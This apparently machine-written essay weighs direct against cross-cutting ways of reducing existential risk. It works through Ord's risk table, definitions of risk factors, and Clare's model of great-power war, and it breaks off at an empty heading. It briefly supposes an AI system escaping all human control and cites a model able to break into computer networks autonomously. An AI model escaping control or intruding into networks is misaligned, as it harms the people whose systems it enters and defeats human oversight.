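# Reducing existential risk directly or through cross-cutting measures

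## The question and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear weapons first gave a small number of people the power to wreck the world, and researchers now also study other dangers, including engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Some people try to lower the risk by working on one danger, while others work on conditions that affect many dangers, such as relations between the great powers. It is an open question which kind of work does more good for the same money and effort.

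Suppose a funder has one million dollars. It could pay for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It could pay for pathogen detection, such as a laboratory that sequences all the genetic material in airport wastewater to look for anything new that is growing exponentially. Or it could pay for diplomacy between nuclear powers, in which current and former officials of rival states meet away from formal negotiations. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, faces this choice because it runs a fund for all three fields. According to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), the fund gave $1.67 million to ten projects that year.

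The options are hard to compare because they produce different things. Alignment research produces methods, which help only if AI developers adopt them. Detection gives earlier warning of an outbreak. Diplomacy, if it works, prevents a war, but nobody can show afterwards that the war would have happened. The obvious common unit is the change in the probability of an existential catastrophe, but nobody can observe that change. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no frequency to measure, and a million dollars can shift the probability only very slightly.

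The benefits also extend across fields. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, that sequencing works on both natural and engineered pathogens and also helps against ordinary influenza. Founders Pledge's list of diplomacy grants includes an unofficial dialogue in Northeast Asia about AI governance, which could also be classed as an AI grant. A funder will undervalue the dialogue if it counts only the lower chance of nuclear war, and overvalue it if it counts every benefit the dialogue might conceivably have.

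### Catastrophe, hazard and vulnerability

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which is the most common definition in the field. Ord describes three forms: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. He does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or whatever species may succeed ours, as a passage in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear.

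Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, from one source or from all sources together. Congress defines it more narrowly in the U.S. Code, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would not count. A low estimate under the statute and a high one under Ord's definition may therefore be compatible. Philosophers also disagree about when a catastrophe has occurred. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves compares definitions that look back on what happened with definitions that look forward to what an event makes likely. If an AI system had escaped all human control but not yet harmed anybody, the catastrophe would already have occurred under some forward-looking definitions, while under a backward-looking one it would depend on what the system went on to do.

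A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. The Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, put the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population or a comparable impact in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as Gizmodo reported. The Black Death passes that threshold, since it may have killed about one person in six, but the 1918 influenza falls short because it killed at most one in twenty, by the figures in HuffPost. Neither was an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered from both.

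A hazard is the event or process that does the damage, such as an asteroid, a pathogen or a misaligned AI system. Vulnerability consists of the features of a society that determine how much damage a given hazard does. Ord notes that during the Covid pandemic the virus spread surprisingly little on aeroplanes, even to people sitting near an infected passenger, and he credits much of this to the way aircraft filter their air. The virus spread far more in badly ventilated rooms. Installing new filters in schools and offices would reduce vulnerability without changing the hazard.

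### Marginal value

Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or work would do, given what people already spend. It can differ greatly from the importance of the problem. Backchannel diplomacy programmes involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropists, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, while work on catastrophic biological risk receives between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions. Another million dollars would enlarge the first budget by 25% to 100%, but would enlarge a $100 million budget by 1%.

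This is a good reason to study diplomacy closely, but it doesn't yet justify funding it. If conversations between former officials rarely change what governments do, doubling their number will achieve very little, however few there were to begin with.

The marginal value of funding also depends on how much other donors give. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation once supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, then withdrew from the field, after which nuclear experts had to leave for other careers. A new donor could now retain an experienced specialist whose salary would previously have been paid anyway. An additional dollar is therefore plausibly worth more than it was before the withdrawal, even if the danger of nuclear war has not changed.

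### Natural and human-made risk

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call a risk natural if it originates outside human control, such as an asteroid strike. All other risks are anthropogenic, or human-made, including nuclear war, climate change, an engineered virus and a misaligned AI system. Pandemics that do not come from a laboratory are harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg count them as natural, but Ord does not, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how such diseases arise and spread.

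The distinction matters mostly because it affects what we can know about the risks. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 in 300 chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would have been (299/300)^2000, or about 1 in 800. The true risk per century is therefore very probably lower than 1 in 300, the ceiling that *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, takes from Ord's earlier work. The argument is weaker for collapse and dystopia than for extinction, because civilisation did not exist for most of those centuries.

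No similar method works for human-made risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and the technologies that worry researchers most are newer. Eighty years without a catastrophe rules out little more than a very high annual risk, so estimates for these hazards depend heavily on judgement.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known set of such judgements is the table in *The Precipice*, which 80,000 Hours reproduces in full. Each entry is Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, in any of its three forms, within the next hundred years.

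| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance within 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
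| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | about 1 in 6 | 17% |
| **Total existential risk** | about 1 in 6 | 17% |

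The entries add up to 19%, which is roughly consistent with the total. This sum slightly overstates the total risk because it double-counts futures in which two catastrophes would each have been enough. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. AI alone accounts for more than half of the sum, and AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories together account for 98%.

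The small figure for nuclear war may surprise people who grew up with it as the standard example of an existential risk. Ord thinks a nuclear war could be an appalling disaster, but he knew of no scientifically established way that a war fought with the arsenals of the time could kill everyone, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation.

Ord offers the numbers in the table as orders of magnitude and adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Errors of that size could change the ranking, since the risk from AI could be as low as 1 in 30 and the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, doubts that this range is wide enough and suspects that anyone's uncertainty here should span more than one order of magnitude. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher William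 MacAskill puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1%. His figure is lower than Ord's partly because Ord also counts collapse and dystopia. 80,000 Hours also warns of a selection effect, in that people tend to study these risks because they already think them large.

Some entries are vague as well as uncertain. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird shows that "unaligned artificial intelligence" could mean several things. An AI system might not try to do what its operators want, which is the case Ord mostly discusses. It might also try but make a catastrophic mistake, faithfully obey a malicious operator, or upset the balance between nuclear powers without having any goals of its own. If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only the first case, his view implies a higher figure for AI as a whole.

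Ord revisited the table in his 2024 talk but published no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and judged that none had "moved that far". He said climate risk had fallen, because emissions were running well below the worst pathway and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He said nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. For pandemics and AI, he found large changes in both directions and no clear overall trend.

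The AI part of that assessment has become outdated fastest. The systems Ord was speaking about could not break into computer networks autonomously. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) cites the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to do so as one reason for more than $1 million in new grants.

His table is therefore best read as one careful author's opinion. It is still useful for worked examples because it covers the whole field in one unit of measurement, and anyone who disagrees with an entry can replace it.

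### Narrow, broad and in between

Aird also compiled a list of "crucial questions for longtermists" in 2020 for Convergence Analysis, a research group. (Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.) He favoured questions on which longtermists disagree in ways that affect what they do. One was where they should stand on the "narrow vs. broad" spectrum of approaches to existential risk. Narrow, or direct, work targets one named hazard, while broad, or cross-cutting, work lowers several risks at once. Aird did not try to answer this question, but he listed it with others that bear on it, such as how high total risk is, how it will change, and how far work on smaller disasters also helps with existential ones.

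Ord's table gives reasons for both approaches. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, which is an argument for working on AI. But the unforeseen and "other" human-made risks together come to more than 5%, which is larger than the entry for engineered pandemics, and nobody can design a project to address a hazard that nobody has foreseen. Aird suggests that the best responses to these categories include better institutional decision-making and research into global priorities. He adds that Ord's numbers measure the size of each risk, not how much of it extra work would remove or how many people are already working on it.

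Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the spectrum more finely. A funder can work on a specific risk, for example by developing ways to deflect asteroids. It can work on a cluster of risks, for example by restricting access to dangerous information that many kinds of malicious group could use. Or it can work on an underlying factor, such as poor global governance, that weakens humanity's defences against many hazards without itself being a likely cause of extinction. They leave open which of these is most effective "on the margin", meaning which would do the most good with additional funding. Once other people have taken the cheapest opportunities in one area, the next dollar may do more good in another, so the best choice can differ between a small foundation and a government, and can change for the same foundation over ten years.

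Founders Pledge at least partly favours cross-cutting measures. Its programme is based on the thesis that the world can get through the arrival of transformative technology safely only if great powers cooperate, but Founders Pledge also makes separate grants for AI safety and biosecurity.

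## What makes a measure direct or cross-cutting

People may call a measure direct or cross-cutting based on how many causal steps lie between it and the lower risk, how many separate causal paths lead there, or how many hazards it affects. These often go together, so a single contrast is usually enough in everyday speech, but some important measures are direct in one sense and cross-cutting in another. An underground refuge, for example, protects its occupants in very few steps, which makes it sound direct, yet it could help against several unrelated hazards.

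### Beckstead's broad and targeted attempts

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) distinguished broad from targeted ways of influencing the far future. Broad approaches "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted approaches aim for more specific effects or a fairly narrow class of ripple effects. In his example of a ripple effect, somebody cures a child's blindness. The child grows up to be a more productive worker, the parents have more free time and the school saves money, and each of these changes affects further people. Beckstead put better education for talented young people at the broad end of the spectrum, stopping an asteroid at the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in between.

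These definitions depend on what the person acting can foresee, not on the number of hazards. They also cover more than existential risk. Beckstead thought that if one generation taught the next slightly better moral values, the far future might go better even if no catastrophe had been averted. A broad attempt in his sense could therefore succeed completely without changing existential risk.

Four years later, Beckstead drew the distinction differently in a podcast interview, Robert Wiblin's *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017). He described a narrow strategy as a bet on a specific problem or outcome, such as preparing for risks from AI. A broad strategy would help in many kinds of outcome, including ones nobody has thought of. His main example was a world where governments and pundits make precise forecasts and are held accountable for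 them, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock has urged. This version comes closer to classifying strategies by how many hazards they address, and some later usage comes closer still. *What are the different types of longtermisms*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes targeted work as work on identifiable scenarios such as misaligned AI or an engineered pandemic.

### Steps and paths

Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, already suspected that people were confusing themselves with the words "broad" and "narrow". He listed six things they might mean. Besides the length of the path and the number of paths, he asked whether a plan works in many possible futures or only one, how many weak links it has, whether a weak link comes early or late, and whether the paths fan out from a bottleneck or narrow down to one. Lobbying to change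 education policy has a bottleneck, since nothing happens unless the law changes, but a new law could do good in many ways.

In a reply, *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention''*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed separate words for the two most useful of these dimensions. He called a measure direct or indirect according to the number of steps, and narrow or broad according to the number of paths. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* later adopted his terms. Its example of a broad measure is promoting peace, which could reduce existential risk in many ways, each involving a long sequence of events. Its example of a narrow measure is a charity giving out bed nets, which families hang up to keep mosquitoes off.

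Wiblin, however, had listed the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, as a *broad* intervention. He was thinking of general human empowerment as the goal, and healthier people can improve the world in many ways. If the goal is only to prevent malaria deaths, bed nets lead to it by one short path. An editor of the EA Forum entry objected to the bed-net example for much the same reason and suggested comparing two measures with the same ultimate objective. Counting steps and paths requires a fixed goal, which for the measures below is a lower probability of existential catastrophe.

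A plan is more likely to work if it depends on fewer steps or has more independent chains of steps that could each succeed. Suppose a plan needs five things to happen in a row, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With three such independent chains, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 70%. Cotton-Barratt was particularly suspicious of measures that are both indirect and narrow, because they depend on one long chain, and a single mistake in the reasoning can eliminate the entire benefit.

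In practice, paths are rarely independent. If all three chains begin with the same law, and it has a 10% chance of passing, the plan has at most a 10% chance of succeeding. Wiblin added that a step can also turn out to be harmful. Having many ways to improve humanity's forecasting doesn't help if better forecasting makes things worse.

Counting steps is also somewhat arbitrary, so a count can't be much more precise than "few" or "many". Wiblin's rule of thumb was to count only events that are less than 99% likely, but he admitted that the answer still depends on how events are grouped. For example, one step with a 90% chance of success can be split into twenty steps that each have about a 99.5% chance. The rule would ignore all twenty, although there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them fails.

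### Hazards

The hazards a measure affects need to be counted separately from its paths, because a measure can work through many paths and still affect only one hazard. More money for a public health agency might lead to earlier detection of outbreaks, faster vaccine trials and more hospital beds, all of which help with pandemics.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out a spectrum along this dimension in 2020, from a specific risk through a class of risks to an underlying factor. They group risks by how a catastrophe starts, spreads and reaches the last survivors. One class consists of accidents that a few people could trigger, such as a nuclear launch after a technical fault or the escape of an engineered pathogen from a laboratory. General safety norms could make both less likely, though the two disasters have little else in common. Regional wars are an example of an underlying factor because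 they can hinder the international cooperation that many defences depend on, even if they come nowhere near killing everyone.

The same division appears within the study of AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses general attributes of a risk to identify broadly applicable safety measures, and maps the causal pathways to harm to identify specific ones. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts to judge each safety measure against each systemic risk separately. The experts had to assume that the law required the measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. Setting aside these political and organisational steps makes it easier to assess how many hazards a measure affects, but it also means that a measure could score well against every risk on the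 list and have almost no chance of becoming law.

### Ten measures sorted

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Steps to lower risk | Paths | Hazards affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | Few: find the object, change its orbit | One | Asteroid impact |
| Alignment research | Several: find a method, persuade developers to use it, have it work on the most powerful systems | Few | Misaligned AI |
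| Limits on AI chips | Several: pass the rules, enforce them, slow development, use the extra time well | Few | Misaligned AI and some misuse of AI |
| Germicidal ultraviolet light | Few: install lamps, keep them running | One | Most airborne pathogens, natural or engineered |
| Refuges | Few: build and staff them, survive inside, rebuild | One | Several, but probably not a hostile AI |
| Foods that need no sunlight | Several: develop them, expand production in time, distribute the food | One | Nuclear winter, large eruptions, asteroid impact |
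| Great-power diplomacy | Many | Many | Nuclear war, AI, engineered pandemics and others |
| Better forecasting | Many | Many | Potentially all that people can foresee |
| Better schooling | Very many | Very many | Potentially all |
| Faster economic growth | Very many | Very many | Potentially all, though it may make some worse |

Asteroid deflection and schooling fit the everyday contrast between direct and cross-cutting measures in every respect, but refuges don't. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' analysis suggests that isolated, self-sufficient shelters could keep people away from a pandemic and keep them alive when the environment outside can no longer support them. Shelters would do less against an adversary that wanted nobody to survive, since it could anticipate the plan and look for them. Foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, similarly cover several hazards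 through one physical mechanism, because soot from burning cities and dust from an asteroid both darken the sky.

Alignment research addresses one hazard, through a fairly long chain of steps. A researcher may find a method that works on today's systems, but developers may ignore it, or it may fail on more capable systems. Judged only by the number of steps, alignment research is less direct than building a refuge.

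"Great-power diplomacy" includes both direct and cross-cutting measures. Better relations between two governments might help them agree on nuclear weapons, AI and laboratory safety. A telephone line for warning each other about missile tests mostly affects the risk of nuclear war. In his 2015 list, Wiblin even classed preventing a war between India and Pakistan as narrow, because he had one particular war in mind.

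The last two rows depend on the idea that a more capable society copes better with threats of any kind. *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's account of a 2013 talk, mentions education, prosperity and effective political institutions as things that help people now and could also help humanity recover from a catastrophe. This may well be true, but it is hard to show that any particular school lowers the risk of extinction. It is even disputed whether economic growth raises or lowers that risk. In the 2017 interview, Wiblin objected that general gains in productivity also help people who do harm, intentionally or not. Beckstead saw reasonable arguments on both sides but thought faster growth was probably good for the long run.

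### Alignment research and the other risks

The table lists one hazard for alignment research, but Beckstead suggested in the same interview that successfully developing very powerful AI would solve many of the other risks to society's future. For example, an AI system that designed vaccines within days would make pandemics less dangerous. This leaves open whether alignment research should count as cross-cutting.

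Whether alignment research is direct or cross-cutting depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. In the futures it saves, that catastrophe would otherwise have left little for a pandemic to destroy. Suppose other hazards would later ruin 8% of those futures, or only 2% if well-aligned AI helped to protect them. The research then raises the chance of avoiding every catastrophe by 0.92 points without the protection and 0.98 points with it, so nearly all of the benefit comes from preventing the AI catastrophe.

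The answer changes if developers would otherwise hold back their most powerful systems until they knew how to align them. Alignment research would then bring the protective systems sooner, and could reduce other risks in the years before those systems would otherwise have arrived. It could also increase other risks, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants would be useful to an operator who wants to make a pathogen.

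One way to decide whether a measure is direct or cross-cutting is to ask whether it would still lower existential risk if the hazard it targets had never existed. If every AI system were safe without any effort, alignment research would be unnecessary, and the helpful AI systems would exist anyway. Alignment research is therefore direct, whatever its side benefits. Diplomacy to prevent nuclear war is clearly cross-cutting, because governments that had never built nuclear weapons would still need to cooperate on AI and pathogens. Any estimate of a direct measure's value should still include its side benefits.

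### Air disinfection

Germicidal ultraviolet light is a very concrete measure. Some lamps shine through the air near the ceiling, while others use a wavelength called far-UVC, which may be safe to use in an occupied room because the outer layer of skin absorbs most of it. The light damages viruses' proteins and genetic material, so it can work before anyone has identified the virus.

*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) presents this breadth as a major advantage against engineered pathogens, which defenders cannot know in advance. Building managers can run the lamps before anybody notices an outbreak, and running them doesn't reveal to an attacker which pathogens the defenders fear most. But the two steps in the table are harder to carry out than they look, because the equipment has to operate nearly every day wherever people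 share indoor air, the public must accept it, and somebody must maintain it. Lerner and colleagues also say that questions remain about the long-term safety and efficacy of far-UVC.

The light also works better on some pathogens than on others. *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens* (Prismasari and Kang, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that viruses with a fatty outer envelope, such as influenza and the virus that causes Covid, need a dose below 3 millijoules per square centimetre. Spores of the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* need more than 1,000, which is impractical. Bacteria in biofilms, the slimy layers that form on surfaces, tolerate 10 to 1,000 times more than free bacteria do. Much of this evidence concerns hospital surfaces, so it does little to weaken the case for using the lamps against pandemic influenza. But it does show that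 "any airborne pathogen" is too strong a claim, particularly if someone released bacterial spores on purpose. The lamps also cannot stop a disease that spreads through mosquito bites.

### One pandemic risk or several

Whether ultraviolet lamps are cross-cutting depends on how one divides up pandemics. Toby Ord's table has separate rows for natural and engineered pandemics. If these are two risks, the lamps are cross-cutting, because they would still be useful if nobody ever engineered a pathogen. They are direct if all pandemics count as a single risk.

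The category is worth splitting because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, natural and engineered pandemics may need different policies even if they spread in the same way and damage the same systems. For example, checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences can obstruct a terrorist but has no effect on a virus that jumps from bats to people.

Nuclear war could also lead to extinction in more than one way. In one scenario, a faulty early-warning system causes a launch, and the resulting nuclear winter kills everyone. In another, a conventional war escalates to nuclear war, civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors. Better warning systems would mainly help prevent launches caused by false alarms, while foods that can be produced without sunlight would mainly help people survive a nuclear winter.

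Such splitting can turn a direct measure into a cross-cutting one without changing how much good it does. On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics account for about 99.7% of the combined risk from the two pandemic entries, so lamps that protected against both would be worth only slightly more than lamps that protected against engineered pathogens alone. Counting hazards can also mislead when the hazards are distinct. Ord puts the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years. A measure that eliminated all three would remove about as much risk as one that reduced his estimate for unaligned AI by a thousandth of its value.

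A fixed list of hazards avoids most of this trouble, and the usual one is adequate: AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and eruptions. From here on, a measure is direct if the case for it depends on one of these hazards, and cross-cutting if it would still lower existential risk if any one of them were removed. Asteroid deflection, alignment research and germicidal light are therefore direct, while refuges, foods that need no sunlight and the last four rows of the table are cross-cutting. Limits on AI chips are a borderline case because they might also slow the design of pathogens with AI tools, but "direct" is the more natural label because governments would adopt them mainly to control AI. A direct measure in this sense can depend on a long chain of steps, whereas for Cotton-Barratt in 2015 "direct" implied a short one. A direct measure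 with six doubtful steps may therefore be a worse bet than a cross-cutting one with two.

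## Risk factors, security factors and systemic vulnerability

Toby Ord's table has no separate row for a war between great powers, such as the United States and China. Such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover, but it could make several of the catastrophes in the table more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that it might push governments to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to pay for new and more dangerous ones. Ord calls this kind of condition an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one, even if it would never be an existential catastrophe itself.

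An existential security factor lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* lists Ord's examples, which include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk. He thinks education and prosperity probably count too. Most cross-cutting measures weaken a risk factor or strengthen a security factor, so comparing them with direct measures requires a way to measure the size of a factor.

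### How large a factor is

Ord's method is to imagine the factor gone and estimate how far total risk would fall. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview about his book, he imagines pressing a button that rules out great-power war for the next century. The same idea can be written as a formula. Let R(f) be total existential risk over the next hundred years when a factor is at level f. The factor's contribution is then

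contribution = R(present level) − R(lowest achievable level).

The "level" of war is the chance that one breaks out. A higher level of a security factor is better, so the gain still available is R(present level) − R(highest achievable level).

Ord guesses that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of total existential risk. Since he puts the total at 1 in 6, great-power war contributes about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. That is about five times his combined estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all natural risks, but half his estimate for engineered pandemics.

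The comparison is fair because a hazard can be measured in the same way. The contribution of asteroids, for example, is total risk minus what total risk would be without them. Ord used this to criticise a habit he saw among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He thought they admired people who worked on asteroids for tackling existential risk itself, but regarded people who worked on relations between China and America as belonging to a different field. By his estimates, great-power war contributes nearly 17,000 times as much risk as asteroids and comets.

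Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 35%, the figure from a model described below. If total risk is 16.7% now and would be 15% without any chance of war, then a war must raise the risk to about 19.8%, because 0.35 × 19.8% + 0.65 × 15% = 16.7%. Reducing the chance of war by one percentage point therefore lowers total risk by about 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,100. This is several hundred times the benefit of eliminating the risk from asteroids and comets altogether.

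In the example, total risk would fall by 1.7 points if war became impossible but rise by 3.1 points if war became certain. Preventing relations from getting worse may therefore do more good than improving them, although the formula for a factor's contribution includes only the improvement. The same applies to security factors. Strengthening an arms-control treaty that already works well may reduce risk only a little, while letting it lapse could greatly increase risk.

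### Overlap

The contributions of different factors need not add up to the total risk. Suppose the only possible catastrophe has a 10% probability and requires a dangerous weapon, a government willing to use it and the failure of a safeguard. Removing any one of these conditions would remove the whole 10%, so the three contributions add up to 30%. Ord makes this point in the interview when he says that after somebody has pressed one magic button, the next will no longer do "what it says on the tin".

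The opposite can happen too. Suppose two governments will refuse to sign a treaty on engineered pathogens if they have either a trade war or a territorial dispute, and they currently have both. Resolving only one would not change their decision, so each factor's individual contribution is zero. A funder who ranked factors one at a time would miss both, even though together they block the treaty.

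A factor can also be defined so broadly that identifying it does little to help funders choose projects. For example, humanity's failure to take existential risk seriously may account for more of the total risk than any hazard does. Ord warns that a very large factor can still be a poor target if almost everything affects it, since one project will then make very little difference to it. He thinks there are probably only a few important risk factors. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks how anyone could confirm that, given that researchers would have to estimate causal effects on an event with little or no precedent.

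The lowest achievable level is also hard to estimate. Ord's button reduces the chance of war to zero, which no diplomat can do. If the chance could only be reduced from 35% to 20%, the contribution in the example above would be 0.7 points instead of 1.7. The achievable level depends on who is acting and how much they can spend, so the president of the United States and a small foundation could correctly give different figures for the same factor.

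### Knowing and causing

Ord describes his thought experiment in two slightly different ways, which can lead to very different answers. In the book he asks how much risk would disappear if you *knew* that the great powers would not go to war. In the interview he asks what would happen if you could *make* it so.

Suppose the coming century is equally likely to be well or badly governed. In a well-governed century, the chance of great-power war is 10% and existential risk is 10%. In a badly governed one, they are 60% and 23.3%. Suppose also that war itself has no effect on existential risk. The overall chance of war is then 35%, and total existential risk is 16.7%. Somebody who learned that there would be no war should conclude that the century will probably be well governed, and should lower their estimate of total risk to 14.1%. But preventing war would not reduce the risk at all, because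 it would not make bad government any less likely.

War very probably has some effect, so the real case lies between this example and the earlier one. But the same problem affects every factor on the usual lists. Rich, educated and peaceful societies may also be good at managing dangerous technology, but that wouldn't show that building more schools would make them better at it.

The forum comment *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and suggests that what counts as a factor depends on what one is trying to change. For example, great-power conflict is an outside factor to somebody who works on biosecurity policy, as bioterrorism is to somebody trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that increases the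 probability of an existential catastrophe, which would even include an asteroid. This looseness is harmless as long as people compare differences in total risk, since relabelling something doesn't change how much risk would remain without it.

The formula also helps with one complaint in *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a red-teaming exercise wrote about the same chapter. They liked the idea of risk factors but saw no clear way to combine it with Ord's other ways of ranking risks. In their example, one person prioritises AI because the probability is highest and there may be no warning, and another prioritises nuclear war partly because it would leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks. The second person's point about vulnerability needs no separate scale, because total risk without nuclear war already excludes both the catastrophes it would cause directly and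 those it would make more likely. The formula doesn't determine how much weight to give to the lack of warning, or to the fact that a nuclear war could start tomorrow.

### Clare's model of great-power war

Ord's estimate of a tenth is a single overall guess. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) tried to build an estimate from its parts, in work done mostly at Founders Pledge. He counted the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers, and thought it 35% likely that at least two of them would fight each other directly in a serious conflict by 2100. Over the same period, he gave a 10% chance to a war deadlier than the Second World War and 0.1% to 1% to a war that kills everyone. He estimated the risk of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1% to 2%.

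The first of these numbers may be low. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives about a one-in-three chance of a new great-power war in roughly the next 30 years. If the annual chance stayed constant, that would imply about 65% by 2100.

Clare describes three pathways from great-power rivalry to an existential catastrophe. Tension could make other risks worse even without a war. A war could itself destroy humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. Or humanity could survive a war but succumb to what followed.

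The third pathway adds very little to Clare's total. In one version, a totalitarian state wins the war and rules forever. Clare gives a 1% chance that such a state takes over the world after a war and a 1% chance that its rule is then permanent, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. In another version, a second disaster kills the survivors, and here he relies on the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. If a war killed 99.99% of humanity and left 800,000 people in 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600.

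That last result depends heavily on the assumption that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. Groups that face the same failed harvests or the same epidemic would tend to die out together. If all of them lived or died together, the chance of extinction would be 90%. Clare may still be right that the risk from this pathway is small, because most large wars would leave far more than 800,000 survivors, but the calculation supports that conclusion less than it appears to.

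Nuclear weapons also contribute little in Clare's model. Rodriguez estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare lowered this to about 5% because scientists dispute the underlying research. Even a severe nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

More than 99% of the risk in the model comes from weapons not yet invented. Clare estimated three steps for a century without a great-power war, then for a century with one.

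| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents transformative new weapons | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| Somebody deploys them | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

Taking 60% for the first step and the middle of each range for the others gives a risk of about 3.8% in a century with a war and 0.8% in a century without one. With a 35% chance of war, the overall risk from new weapons is 1.9%. War contributes 1.1 percentage points of this in Ord's sense, because a risk of 0.8% would remain if nobody ever went to war. Some of the catastrophes that happen during a war would have happened without it.

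These middle values are very uncertain. With the first step again set at 60%, the low ends of the ranges give a risk of 0.09% for a century with a war, and the high ends give 10.5%. Clare did not regard his probabilities as robust, and expected later research to change some of them by a factor of ten. He also found it hard to imagine what the weapons would be, and compared himself to somebody in the 1930s who had seen machine guns and mustard gas but could not foresee the atomic bomb.

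### The missing pathway

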